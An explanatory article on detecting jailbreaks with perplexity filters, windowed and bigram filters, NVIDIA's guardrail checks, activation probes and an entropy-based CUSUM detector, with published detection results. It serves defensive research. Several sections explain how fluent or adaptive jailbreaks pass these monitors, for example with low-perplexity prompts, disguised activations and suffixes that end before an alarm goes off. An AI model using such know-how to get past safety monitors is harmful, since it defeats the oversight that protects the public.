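# Jailbreaks that pass both perplexity filters and activation monitors

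## The two monitors and the three conditions a prompt must meet

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse requests such as those for help with building weapons, and many add automatic checks in case the training fails. A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose text looks improbable. A latent-space monitor examines the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, and blocks the prompt if those numbers look harmful or unusual. Both checks rely on quantities that a language model produces in its ordinary operation. To get a forbidden answer from a system that uses both, a single prompt must pass the filter, pass the monitor, and still work on the model.

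### Tokens, probabilities and activations

Before a language model can process a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives a vocabulary size of about 50,000 for a small model. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) examines larger models with vocabularies of roughly 100,000.

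Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability goes to "Paris" and almost none to "xylophone". Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain. For a text of just three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, the product is

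$$P(abc) = P(a)\times P(b \text{ after } a)\times P(c \text{ after } ab).$$

A model that generates text can also score text that someone else wrote. When given a prompt, it assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number, which is high for improbable text.

Activations arise on the way from the tokens to the probabilities. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the small model just mentioned), and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two updates to each vector. The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward update transforms each token's vector on its own. In the notation of Lombardo and colleagues,

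$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token after layer $\ell$. From the vector that leaves the last layer, the model calculates the next-token probabilities. The activations are all of these vectors, one per token per layer. If the small model has twelve layers, a prompt of 20 tokens yields 20 × 12 × 768 = 184,320 numbers. Because attention carries information forward, the vector at the final token can reflect the entire prompt, and a monitor may find traces there of what the prompt asks for, however the writer worded it.

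An attacker who types into a chat window cannot set the activations directly. The text and the model's weights (the fixed numbers that training produced) determine them, so the attacker can change the activations only by choosing different words.

### Gibberish suffixes and readable rewrites

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, meaning that the attacker is the system's user, not a third party who plants instructions somewhere such as a web page. Jailbreak prompts vary widely, but one difference matters most for a perplexity filter.

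Some jailbreaks are found by an automatic search over strings of tokens. They typically consist of a harmful request in plain English followed by a suffix of word fragments and symbols that no person would write. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested 20-token suffixes in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. The suffixes worked 79% of the time against the unprotected chat model Vicuna-7B, but a simple perplexity filter caught every one.

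Other jailbreaks contain no improbable wording and read like something a person might send. The writer rephrases the request in ordinary prose, perhaps inside a story or a role-play, or gives an innocent-sounding reason for asking. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a perplexity filter blocked all 100 prompts with a gibberish suffix but none of 100 fluent ones at the same threshold.

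### Where the monitors sit, and what a prompt has to do

The perplexity filter checks each prompt before the model responds and blocks those that fail. It needs a language model to supply the probabilities, which can be a separate model or, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the model it protects. Either way, the score depends on how predictable the words are, and a polite, grammatical request for something dangerous can be as predictable as one for a recipe.

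The latent-space monitor reads the model's internal activations and comes in two main types. A harmfulness probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless activations. An anomaly detector learns only from ordinary activations and flags any that lie far from them. The case for monitoring activations rests on findings such as those of *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), where jailbreaks appeared as "subtle, structured changes" on top of otherwise normal processing. These changes give defenders something to detect, but because they are small, they are easier to miss.

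With both monitors in place, an attack succeeds only if one prompt meets three conditions:

1. The text passes the filter. Its perplexity, and that of any shorter stretch the filter checks separately, stays below the threshold.
2. The activations pass the monitor, so its score also stays below the threshold.
3. The model still gives the harmful answer.

A prompt that meets the last two conditions together has disguised activations: the monitor scores them as harmless although the model is producing harmful content. (Papers usually call such activations obfuscated.)

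Meeting one of the conditions is often easy. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna-7B, plain harmful requests always passed the perplexity filter, but a probe on a middle layer blocked 89 of 100, and the unprotected model gave harmful answers to only 7% of them. When requests had a gibberish suffix, the filter blocked them all, while the probe blocked just 22 of 100 and the unprotected model gave harmful answers 32% of the time.

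To succeed, a single prompt must pass the perplexity filter, pass the activation probe, and get the model to give the harmful answer the attacker wanted. An attacker who has one prompt that passes the filter and a different one that passes the probe has not yet beaten both monitors. Even a prompt that passes both may fail, because the attacker may have reworded the request so much that the model no longer gives the wanted answer. The model's answers also matter when judging a monitor. On a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, the same researchers' probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but hardly reduced the number of harmful answers, because the model would have refused the blocked prompts anyway.

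### Measuring a monitor

Each monitor scores a prompt and blocks it if the score is above a threshold the operator chooses. Operators usually score a collection of harmless prompts and set the threshold so that only a small share of them, say 1%, score above it. The table gives invented counts for a test with 10,000 harmless prompts and 100 jailbreaks.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
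| Harmless prompts | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the monitor flags, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that it flags, here 40 out of 100. Recall should be reported together with the false positive rate, as "40% recall at a 1% false positive rate", because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. The attack success rate is the share of all attempts that end in a harmful answer after every safeguard has acted. If 30 of the 60 jailbreaks that the monitor missed get a harmful answer, and the rest get a refusal or a useless reply, the attack success rate is 30 out of 100, or 30%.

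Recall reported without a false positive rate can make a worthless monitor look modestly useful. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examined a monitor that adds up a harmfulness score over the turns of a conversation. It flagged 12% of successful attacks and 15% of clean conversations, which is worse than flagging at random.

Many papers instead report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors, but it is a poor guide to how a detector performs at the threshold it runs with. For example, if every jailbreak scores higher than exactly 94% of harmless prompts, the AUROC is 0.94. But a threshold that allows 5% false positives lies above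 95% of harmless prompts, so the monitor catches no jailbreaks.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internals against twelve families of published jailbreaks. On Llama-2, one detector had an AUROC of 0.942 for one family, yet it caught 11% of the prompts at a 5% false positive budget and none at 1%. It would have caught them all if the measured false positive rate had been allowed to rise from 5.4% to 7.6%. Across all four detectors and four models, the best average recall over the twelve families at a 1% budget was about 42%.

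If a monitor sees a million harmless prompts a day, a 1% false-positive rate means 10,000 wrong flags a day, and a 5% rate means 50,000. If 100 jailbreaks arrive with those prompts and the monitor catches 40 at the 1% rate, only about one flag in 250 is correct, and reviewers will spend nearly all their time on innocent users. Jain and colleagues found that their perplexity filters flagged somewhat under one in ten ordinary prompts and judged that dropping so many would be untenable.

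A threshold that meets the false positive budget on one set of harmless prompts may also exceed it on another. Tehabsim and colleagues set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate on curated instructions, but on real users' messages one detector's rate was between 12% and 27%, depending on the model. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a nominal 1% rate rose to 26% on harmless prompts that a benchmark's designers had written as counterparts to harmful ones. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a probe flagged 79% of the jailbreak prompts that the model had answered, at a threshold that flagged around 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The same threshold flagged 35% of reworded harmless prompts, whereas the model refused 4.5% of them. The probe was evidently responding partly to the rewording rather than to harm. A high recall figure is therefore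 hard to trust without knowing which harmless prompts were used to set the threshold.

Attack success rates can also be misleading, because they depend on how answers are graded and how many attempts the attacker gets. Another language model usually judges whether an answer is harmful. When Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 answers that an automatic grader had marked as harmful, only 3 met a stricter test of whether anyone could act on them. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), sophisticated attackers get past safeguards around half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 7% per attempt would be enough to produce that result.

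### What the attacker knows

NIST sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, a black-box attacker can do little more than send queries, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. For the two monitors, it helps to specify more precisely what feedback the attacker gets from each attempt.

An attacker who can read the model's weights and activations, as anyone can when a developer publishes the weights, can calculate a draft prompt's perplexity and activations before sending it, though the monitor may still be private. An attacker who sees only scores, such as token probabilities or a monitor's rating, can still tell whether a change brought the prompt closer to the threshold. One who sees only answers learns much less per attempt, and in a system with two monitors can't tell from a bare refusal whether the filter, the latent-space monitor or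 the model's own training was responsible. Operators can exploit this by returning less information with each answer, which NIST lists among the possible defences.

Defenders have to judge how much access an attacker will have. Jain and colleagues argue for the gray-box case because an attacker who holds the weights can simply retrain the model to stop refusing and doesn't need a jailbreak. This is true for a copy of the model on the attacker's own computer. But access to an open model's weights can also help an attacker jailbreak a company's hosted service, because prompts developed on an open model sometimes work on a closed one.

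Attackers also differ in whether they adapt, regardless of their access. A fixed attacker sends known jailbreaks unchanged, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts prompts to it. The adjustment can be as crude as writing in complete sentences after hearing that there is a perplexity filter. The low recall figures from Tehabsim and colleagues come from fixed attackers. Detection can be much worse against adaptive ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.93 and blocked 89 of 100 plain requests, but it blocked none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attacker on the same model.

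An adaptive attacker who faces both monitors has to satisfy them with the same words, which gives defenders some hope. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about $10^{94}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. If only ten tokens at each position would read naturally, about $10^{20}$ remain. The filter therefore removes nearly all the strings an attacker could use to steer the activations, but still leaves an enormous number. In 2023 this restriction seemed crippling. When Jain and colleagues required their attack to keep perplexity low, it soon did no better than a harmful request with no jailbreak. They attributed this largely to the weak search methods available at the time, and the fluent prompts of 2026 pass such filters easily. Passing the filter is only the first condition, however, and it is still unknown whether having to stay readable makes activations harder to disguise.

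## How a perplexity filter scores a prompt

Every perplexity filter starts with a language model's token probabilities. Filters differ in how they combine those probabilities, which model supplies them and where the operator sets the threshold. How hard a filter is to get past depends on what it measures and over how much text.

### From token probabilities to a score

Taking the natural logarithm of a token's probability and reversing the sign gives the token's surprisal, in units called nats. A token that the model was certain of has a surprisal of 0. A token with a probability of 1 in 20 has a surprisal of about 3 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 22,000 has about 10. Perplexity averages the surprisals and then undoes the logarithm. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, an early test of the idea against jailbreaks, define it as

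$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th of the prompt's $n$ tokens and $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick each token from 20 equally likely options.

Dividing by $n$ keeps a long prompt from scoring higher than a short one simply because it has more tokens. (Jain and colleagues print the formula without the division in one place, but the test their filter applies includes it.) Because the score is an average, a short run of very improbable tokens can go unnoticed in a long, ordinary prompt.

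Nonsense can have low perplexity. The search program that Alon and Kamfonas used to produce gibberish suffixes starts from a row of 20 exclamation marks. Prompts that still ended in that row had perplexities below 18, because after a few exclamation marks another one is easy to predict. Those prompts didn't work as jailbreaks, so missing them did no harm, but they show that the filter measures how predictable a text is and doesn't check whether it makes sense.

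### Whole prompts, fixed windows and sliding windows

Suppose an attacker writes 90 ordinary tokens with an average surprisal of 3 nats, then adds a 10-token gibberish suffix with an average of 10 nats. The simplest filter scores the whole prompt at once. The average over all 100 tokens is (90 × 3 + 10 × 10) / 100 = 3.7 nats, which gives a perplexity of about 40. That is only twice the perplexity of the ordinary text alone, and many harmless prompts score higher.

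A windowed filter instead scores short stretches of the prompt separately and blocks the whole prompt if any score exceeds the threshold. If one window holds exactly the ten suffix tokens, its perplexity is about 22,000.

| Text scored | Average surprisal (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The 90 ordinary tokens | 3 | 20 |
| The whole prompt | 3.7 | 40 |
| A 10-token window with 5 suffix tokens | 6.5 | 665 |
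| A 10-token window with all 10 suffix tokens | 10 | 22,026 |

With fixed windows, the filter cuts the prompt into consecutive chunks, so the result depends on where the cuts fall. If the gibberish sits at tokens 86 to 95 instead of at the end, two chunks each contain half of it. Each scores about 665, so a filter with a threshold of 1,000 would miss both. A sliding window avoids this by moving forward one token at a time. A 100-token prompt then gives 91 overlapping windows instead of ten separate chunks, and one of them is certain to contain all the gibberish. The extra windows need little computation, because the scoring model can calculate all the token probabilities in one pass and the filter only has to average them over each window.

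The best window length depends on the length of the improbable stretch. A much longer window dilutes the signal, while a very short one reacts to any single odd word. Jain and colleagues used fixed chunks and compared several lengths against suffixes of 5, 10 and 20 tokens. Ten-token chunks worked best on average. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* applies the idea to individual tokens, using the surrounding text as further evidence.

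A windowed filter flags more harmless prompts than a whole-prompt filter because each window is another chance to exceed the threshold. In Jain and colleagues' tests, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%, averaged over the five chat models.

### Setting the threshold and choosing the scoring model

No natural cut-off separates probable from improbable text, and developers have chosen thresholds in different ways. Jain and colleagues set theirs at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English with no jailbreak attached. All of these requests therefore pass by design, and the filter flags one only if an attacker's additions raise its perplexity above the threshold. This procedure does not control the false positive rate, which ended up between 6% and 9%.

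Alon and Kamfonas tuned their threshold on a mixture of attacks and harmless prompts. They chose the value with the best F2 score, a measure that combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The F2 score penalises missed attacks more than false alarms. A filter that catches every attack scores 0.83 if half its flags are false alarms, while a filter with no false alarms scores 0.56 if it misses half the attacks. The best threshold was 997, which later work often rounds to 1,000.

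Setting the threshold from harmless text alone fixes the false positive rate in advance. The share of attacks the filter catches then depends on how many have a perplexity above that threshold.

A threshold is meaningful only for the model that produced the scores. Jain and colleagues had each chat model score its own prompts and set every threshold by the same rule. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% of ordinary instructions with ChatGLM as the scorer and 16% with Guanaco. Using the protected model as the scorer adds little computation, since it already computes the token probabilities when it processes a prompt. With a separate scorer, the operator can replace the protected model without setting a new threshold.

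Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes little compute to run, but its training data were mostly English web pages. The choice of model can affect accuracy. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect machine-written text rather than jailbreaks, had a false positive rate about six percentage points higher with GPT-2 than with GPT-Neo, a model with more varied training data. It was also less reliable with GPT-2 on languages other than English.

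### Why harmless prompts raise alarms

In a short prompt, a single surprising token can dominate the average. A token that adds 10 nats to the total raises the average of a five-token prompt by 2 nats, which multiplies the perplexity by more than seven. In a 100-token prompt, the same token raises the perplexity by about 11%. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad", and 1,045 for the misspelled "This film is goodd". A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would therefore block a harmless sentence because of one extra letter. The correctly spelled sentences also score well above the invented prompt with a gibberish suffix, which has a perplexity of 40, so no whole-prompt threshold could pass these sentences and block that prompt.

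A prompt of one token may have no score. When Alon and Kamfonas ran their filter on people's messages to GPT-4, "Hi", "Yes", "continue" and "433" got no valid score because GPT-2 had no earlier token to predict them from. Such messages are normal in the middle of a conversation. An operator can score them together with the earlier turns or exempt very short prompts from the filter.

Code, mathematics and unusual symbols also tended to raise the scores in their data. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) adds web addresses to the list. A web address may contain an identifier that, like a password or serial number, no model could predict. Windowed filters are especially prone to these high scores because one long web address can fill a ten-token window.

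Text in languages other than English is at a disadvantage when GPT-2 scores it, for two reasons. GPT-2 saw little of it in training, and the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, may break it into fragments. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives the example of a three-character Chinese greeting that GPT-2's tokenizer splits into six tokens, none of which means anything alone. This problem will come up constantly in a public chatbot, though it may never arise in an English-only customer service tool.

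The same study found that improbable-looking text can also score too low. Zychlinski and Kainan encoded about 20,000 English prompts in five ways, including writing them backwards and shifting every letter by three places in the alphabet. When scored by small versions of three current models, the encoded and ordinary prompts had perplexities that overlapped too much to separate them cleanly. Counting characters per token worked far better. A tokenizer has single tokens for common English words but has to build encoded text from small pieces, so a 613-character passage took 128 tokens in plain English and 294 with its letters shifted. A threshold on that ratio sorted over 99% of the prompts correctly without a language model, but it would not help against a jailbreak in ordinary English.

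### Adding length to perplexity

Most of the harmless prompts with very high perplexities in Alon and Kamfonas's data were short. Gibberish-suffix attacks can't be very short, because they contain a full request as well as the suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, using only each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. Such a classifier can let through a two-word message whose perplexity would be suspicious in a 50-word prompt.

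The dataset contained 1,407 machine-made attack prompts, 79 handwritten jailbreaks and about 175,000 harmless prompts. Nearly 90% of the machine-made prompts scored above 1,000, but so did some harmless ones, a few of which scored ten times higher than the attacks. On the test portion, a threshold of 1,000 had an F2 score of 87.2%, and the two-number classifier reached 94.2%. The classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks, and its scores imply only a few false alarms among about 26,000 harmless prompts.

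The filter caught none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks, because their perplexity matched that of ordinary text and their length matched that of many harmless prompts. The low false alarm rate may not hold in real use. Two-thirds of the harmless prompts came from one dataset of written-up instructions, and the researchers wanted data closer to what users actually send.

### Counting word pairs instead of running a model

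Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replace the neural network with a table of counts. An N-gram is a run of N tokens, and their filter uses pairs, or bigrams. It estimates the probability of a token from the one token before it:

$$P(b \text{ after } a) \approx \frac{\text{number of times } ab \text{ occurs}}{\text{number of times } a \text{ occurs}}.$$

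If "capital" occurs 1,000 times in a large body of text and "of" follows it 400 times, a filter that counts word pairs estimates the probability of "of" after "capital" as 0.4. The filter also has to reserve a little probability for pairs that never occur in the text, because otherwise a single new pair in a prompt would make the perplexity infinite.

A bigram table predicts text much less accurately than a language model, but its scores do not depend on which chat model is under attack, so researchers can judge attacks on different models by the same standard. An analyst can also look up which pair of tokens pushed a prompt over the threshold, whereas a neural network's probability comes without an explanation.

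The filter slides an eight-token window along the prompt. Boreiko and colleagues calibrated it on natural text, setting the threshold at 38,276 so that 99.9% of that text passes. The threshold of 1,000 that suited GPT-2 is on a different scale. The bigram table predicts each token from only the one before it, so it gives ordinary writing a much higher perplexity than GPT-2 does. The threshold also has to exceed the highest-perplexity window in nearly every harmless text. A GPT-2 filter with a threshold of 38,276 would let through the suffix window in the worked example, which has a perplexity of 22,000.

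Calibrating a filter on real text gives priority to avoiding wrong flags on harmless prompts. One wrong flag in a thousand is a small fraction of the rate for Jain and colleagues' filters. However, the guarantee covers only text that resembles the calibration set, and Boreiko and colleagues report rejection rates separately for different languages. An operator with users in several countries would need to check the rate for each language before relying on the overall figure.

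### A filter in use: NVIDIA's two checks

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a software library for adding safeguards to chatbots, includes perplexity checks. Its documentation page, *Jailbreak Protection*, gives the default thresholds and test results for two checks that score prompts with a larger version of GPT-2.

One check looks for gibberish at the beginning or end of the input. It flags an input of more than 20 words if either end has a perplexity above 1,845.65. NVIDIA set this threshold at the second-lowest score among 50 prompts containing machine-made gibberish. The check flags 49 of those 50 prompts and 0.04% of the harmless prompts in NVIDIA's test data. The high detection rate is nearly guaranteed because the threshold came from the same 50 attacks, so new attacks would be a fairer test. The false positive rate is still impressive. If real traffic resembled the test data, the check would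 wrongly flag 400 of every million harmless prompts.

Unlike a normal perplexity filter, the other check is more likely to flag an input when its perplexity is low. It divides the input's length by its perplexity and flags the input if the result is above 89.79. An input with a length of 3,000 and a perplexity of 20 scores 150 and is flagged. At a perplexity of 40, it would score 75 and pass. The check therefore tends to flag long, fluent text. Many handwritten jailbreaks fit this description because they contain pages of role-play instructions.

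In NVIDIA's tests, this check caught 31% of jailbreaks and flagged 7.4% of harmless prompts. The threshold is the average score of the jailbreaks in the test data, and a few extremely high scores raise that average, so most jailbreaks score below it. NVIDIA's staff found some mislabelled examples among the false positives, along with many prompts that resembled system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. They consider the check generally safe for simple question answering. It might be less suitable for a company whose users paste in long documents.

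NVIDIA warns that both checks are for English and will produce significantly more false positives on other languages and on code. With the checks on a separate server, as NVIDIA recommends, scoring a prompt took 115 milliseconds on average with a GPU and about two seconds without one.

### From near-total detection to silence

In 2023 perplexity filters seemed to work well against machine-generated jailbreaks. Jain and colleagues tested them on five models and found that at most 1% of prompts with gibberish suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter, and none passed the windowed one. Because the filters also flagged many harmless prompts, the researchers suggested treating a high score as a reason for further checks, or as a sign that an account belongs to a malicious user, rather than blocking the prompt outright.

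The filters also held up when the attacker knew about them. When the attacker required low perplexity, almost every attack prompt passed the whole-prompt filter and only about 20% passed the windowed filter, but the suffixes no longer worked as jailbreaks. Attackers had routinely defeated this kind of detector in image recognition, because a program can adjust pixels by tiny amounts but has to swap whole tokens in text.

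Better search methods have since weakened that protection. Boreiko and colleagues found that attacks adapted to their bigram filter still succeed, though less often than without it. They also describe low perplexity as a de facto requirement for jailbreak methods now. Many newer methods have a language model write the prompt, so the text is fluent from the start.

Google tested a perplexity filter on Gemini 1.5 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads for its user, such as an email. The filter works the same way on these attacks as on jailbreaks. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, it caught 75% of gibberish attacks on one version of the model and 69% on another, but none of the attacks from two methods that produce readable text. On the later Gemini 2.0, gibberish attacks succeeded 98% of the time with a perplexity filter in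 place, even though nobody had adapted them to evade it.

Publicly shared jailbreaks pass perplexity filters just as easily. *Breaking the Assumptions*, a 2026 audit of six input-side defences, took 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and Discord. Most relied on role-play, invented scenarios or rewording. The researchers ran the prompts on six open-weight models and scored each one at five thresholds with a sliding ten-token window, producing 3,000 records. The perplexity detector flagged none of them, although 346 were successful jailbreaks.

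Those 346 include each pairing of a prompt with a model five times, once per threshold, so they amount to roughly 69 successes in 600 attempts. About three-quarters of them came from one model, IBM's Granite 4.1, while two of the six models resisted every prompt. Whether a jailbreak succeeded therefore depended mostly on the model's training.

The audit has weaknesses as a test of the filter. Its thresholds run from 2 to 10, so they can't be plain perplexity values, which are often 20 or more for ordinary text. The paper calls the detector "token-ratio" and counts another 803 records as filtered by that heuristic without an above-threshold signal, which leaves it unclear what the detector did with them. It also reports no run on gibberish prompts, which would have been a useful control because a broken detector would have raised no alarms either. Still, the result agrees with the 23 handwritten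 jailbreaks that Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed, with Google's readable attacks, and with the results for fluent prompts in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test of seven safeguards.

The people who wrote the audit's prompts were trying to persuade a chatbot, which ordinary prose happened to do, and had not adapted them to the filter. The audit therefore can't show how well a filter would work against someone trying to defeat it, but it does show that many attackers can pass one without trying to. According to the researchers, the jailbreaks' perplexity was at or below that of harmless text, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also reject most harmless prompts. A detector for fluent jailbreaks has to use more than average probability. It could use entropy, for example, which measures how widely the model spreads its predictions at each token.

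## Statistical signs left in fluent adversarial text

A perplexity filter uses only the probabilities of the tokens that appear in the prompt. Next-token entropy uses the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary to measure how uncertain the model is about the next token. Entropy can rise in an adversarial prompt whose perplexity looks normal.

### Surprise and uncertainty

Entropy is the average surprisal of all the tokens that could come next, weighted by their probabilities:

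$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t})\,\log p(v \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $v$ runs through the vocabulary. Suppose that at one position the model gives one token a probability of 0.75 and another 0.25. The entropy is 0.56 nats. At a second position it gives one token 0.25 and 75 others 0.01 each, and the entropy is 3.8 nats. If the token with a probability of 0.25 comes next in both places, its surprisal is 1.39 nats both times. The two positions therefore add the same amount to the perplexity, although the model was far more uncertain at the second.

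In a long text sampled at random from a model's own predictions, the average surprisal would be close to the average entropy. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, found that human writing behaves in much the same way, with the gap between a word's surprisal and the entropy at that point clustering around zero. Many common text-generation methods produce lower surprisals because they favour probable tokens.

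Perplexity can stay normal while entropy rises. For example, entropy and surprisal might both average 2 nats in a request, while entropy averages 3 nats in the machine-written suffix that follows. If the program that wrote the suffix mostly chose tokens to which the model assigned high probability, surprisal may still average 2 nats there. Perplexity is then about 7.4 in both parts, but entropy is higher in the suffix.

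### From entropies to an alarm

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) built a detector for lasting rises in entropy in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. Their intuition is that high entropy gives an attacker more plausible tokens to choose from, which makes it easier to change the wording and keep the text fluent.

The detector first estimates the normal entropy for a given model and application from the system prompt, which comes before every user's message. The baseline $\hat\mu$ is the median entropy of the system prompt's tokens. The spread $\hat\sigma$ is the median absolute deviation from that baseline, multiplied by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation.

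For example, if a five-token system prompt has entropies of 0.5, 1.3, 2.0, 2.6 and 6.0, the median is 2.0. The distances from it are 1.5, 0.7, 0, 0.6 and 4.0. Their median is 0.7, which scales to a spread of about 1.0. The ordinary standard deviation would be about 2.1, mostly because of the 6.0.

The detector then expresses each entropy in the user's message as a number of spreads above or below the baseline:

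$$Z_t = \frac{H_t-\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}.$$

It adds up these values with CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1}+Z_t-k), \qquad W_0=0.$$

The constant $k$, called the slack, is subtracted from the sum at every token. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set it to 0 in their main experiments. The sum resets to zero whenever it would become negative, because a negative sum only means that recent values look normal, as Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*. Without the reset, a long run of low values could hide a later rise.

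The detector raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. It estimates that the suffix starts right after the last token before the alarm where $W_t$ was zero, or at the first token if there was no such token. The entropies in the table are invented. The baseline of 2.0 and spread of 1.0 come from the example, and the threshold is 4.

| Token | Entropy | $Z_t$ | $W_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
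| 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 4.4 (alarm) |

Token 2 has the highest entropy, but the sum falls back to zero right after it. Tokens 5 to 8 each have lower entropy, but together they push the sum over its threshold. The sum is last zero at token 4, so the detector places the start of the suffix at token 5. A threshold on individual token entropies low enough to catch any of the last four tokens would also have flagged token 2.

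Real thresholds are much higher. Alshaalan and Rodrigues show one of 43.9 for LLaMA-2-7B. If the sum starts at zero and entropy stays one spread above the baseline, it would take 44 tokens to set off the alarm. A 20-token suffix would have to average about 2.2 spreads above the baseline. In their tests, gibberish suffixes raised the sum abruptly but fluent ones raised it gradually, so a short fluent suffix could end before the alarm goes off.

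The detector, like a perplexity filter that uses the protected model as its scorer, adds almost no computation. But it needs the full set of probabilities at each token, which many commercial services don't reveal to outside developers. In classical theory, CUSUM is guaranteed to detect a change as quickly as possible for a given false alarm rate, but only if observations are independent. Each token in a text depends on those before it, and the researchers don't claim this guarantee.

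### A test with matched perplexity

The benchmark has 1,012 adversarial prompts for each of six open-weight models. Each prompt combines a harmful request with a suffix from one of five automatic attack methods. One method, which produces gibberish, supplied 200 of the prompts. The researchers chose 1,012 harmless prompts, half of them multilingual questions and half general instructions, to match the perplexity distribution of prompts from three attack methods designed to produce fluent text.

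On LLaMA-2-7B, the entropy detector had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.46 for whole-prompt perplexity. Perplexity scored low because of the matching, so its score is little evidence of how the filter would perform on ordinary traffic. Windowed perplexity is a fairer comparison.

The researchers compared the two using the F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight. When half the prompts are harmful, a detector that flags everything scores 0.67. Whole-prompt perplexity scored no higher than that on any of the six models. The windowed figures below use the window length that worked best on each model.

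| Model | F1, entropy detector | F1, best window | AUROC, entropy detector | AUROC, best window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The advantage is clearest on the two LLaMA models. On Vicuna-13B, the detector's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.11 across five data splits, so a lead of 0.03 is weak evidence of an advantage.

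The detector was also better than windowed filters at locating the attack. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks that it flagged inside the suffix. The rest were harmless prompts, and it never flagged the request before the suffix. For windowed filters, the share flagged inside the suffix was between 17% and 46%, partly because a window can include text from both the request and the suffix. An operator who knows where a suffix starts could remove it or show it to a reviewer.

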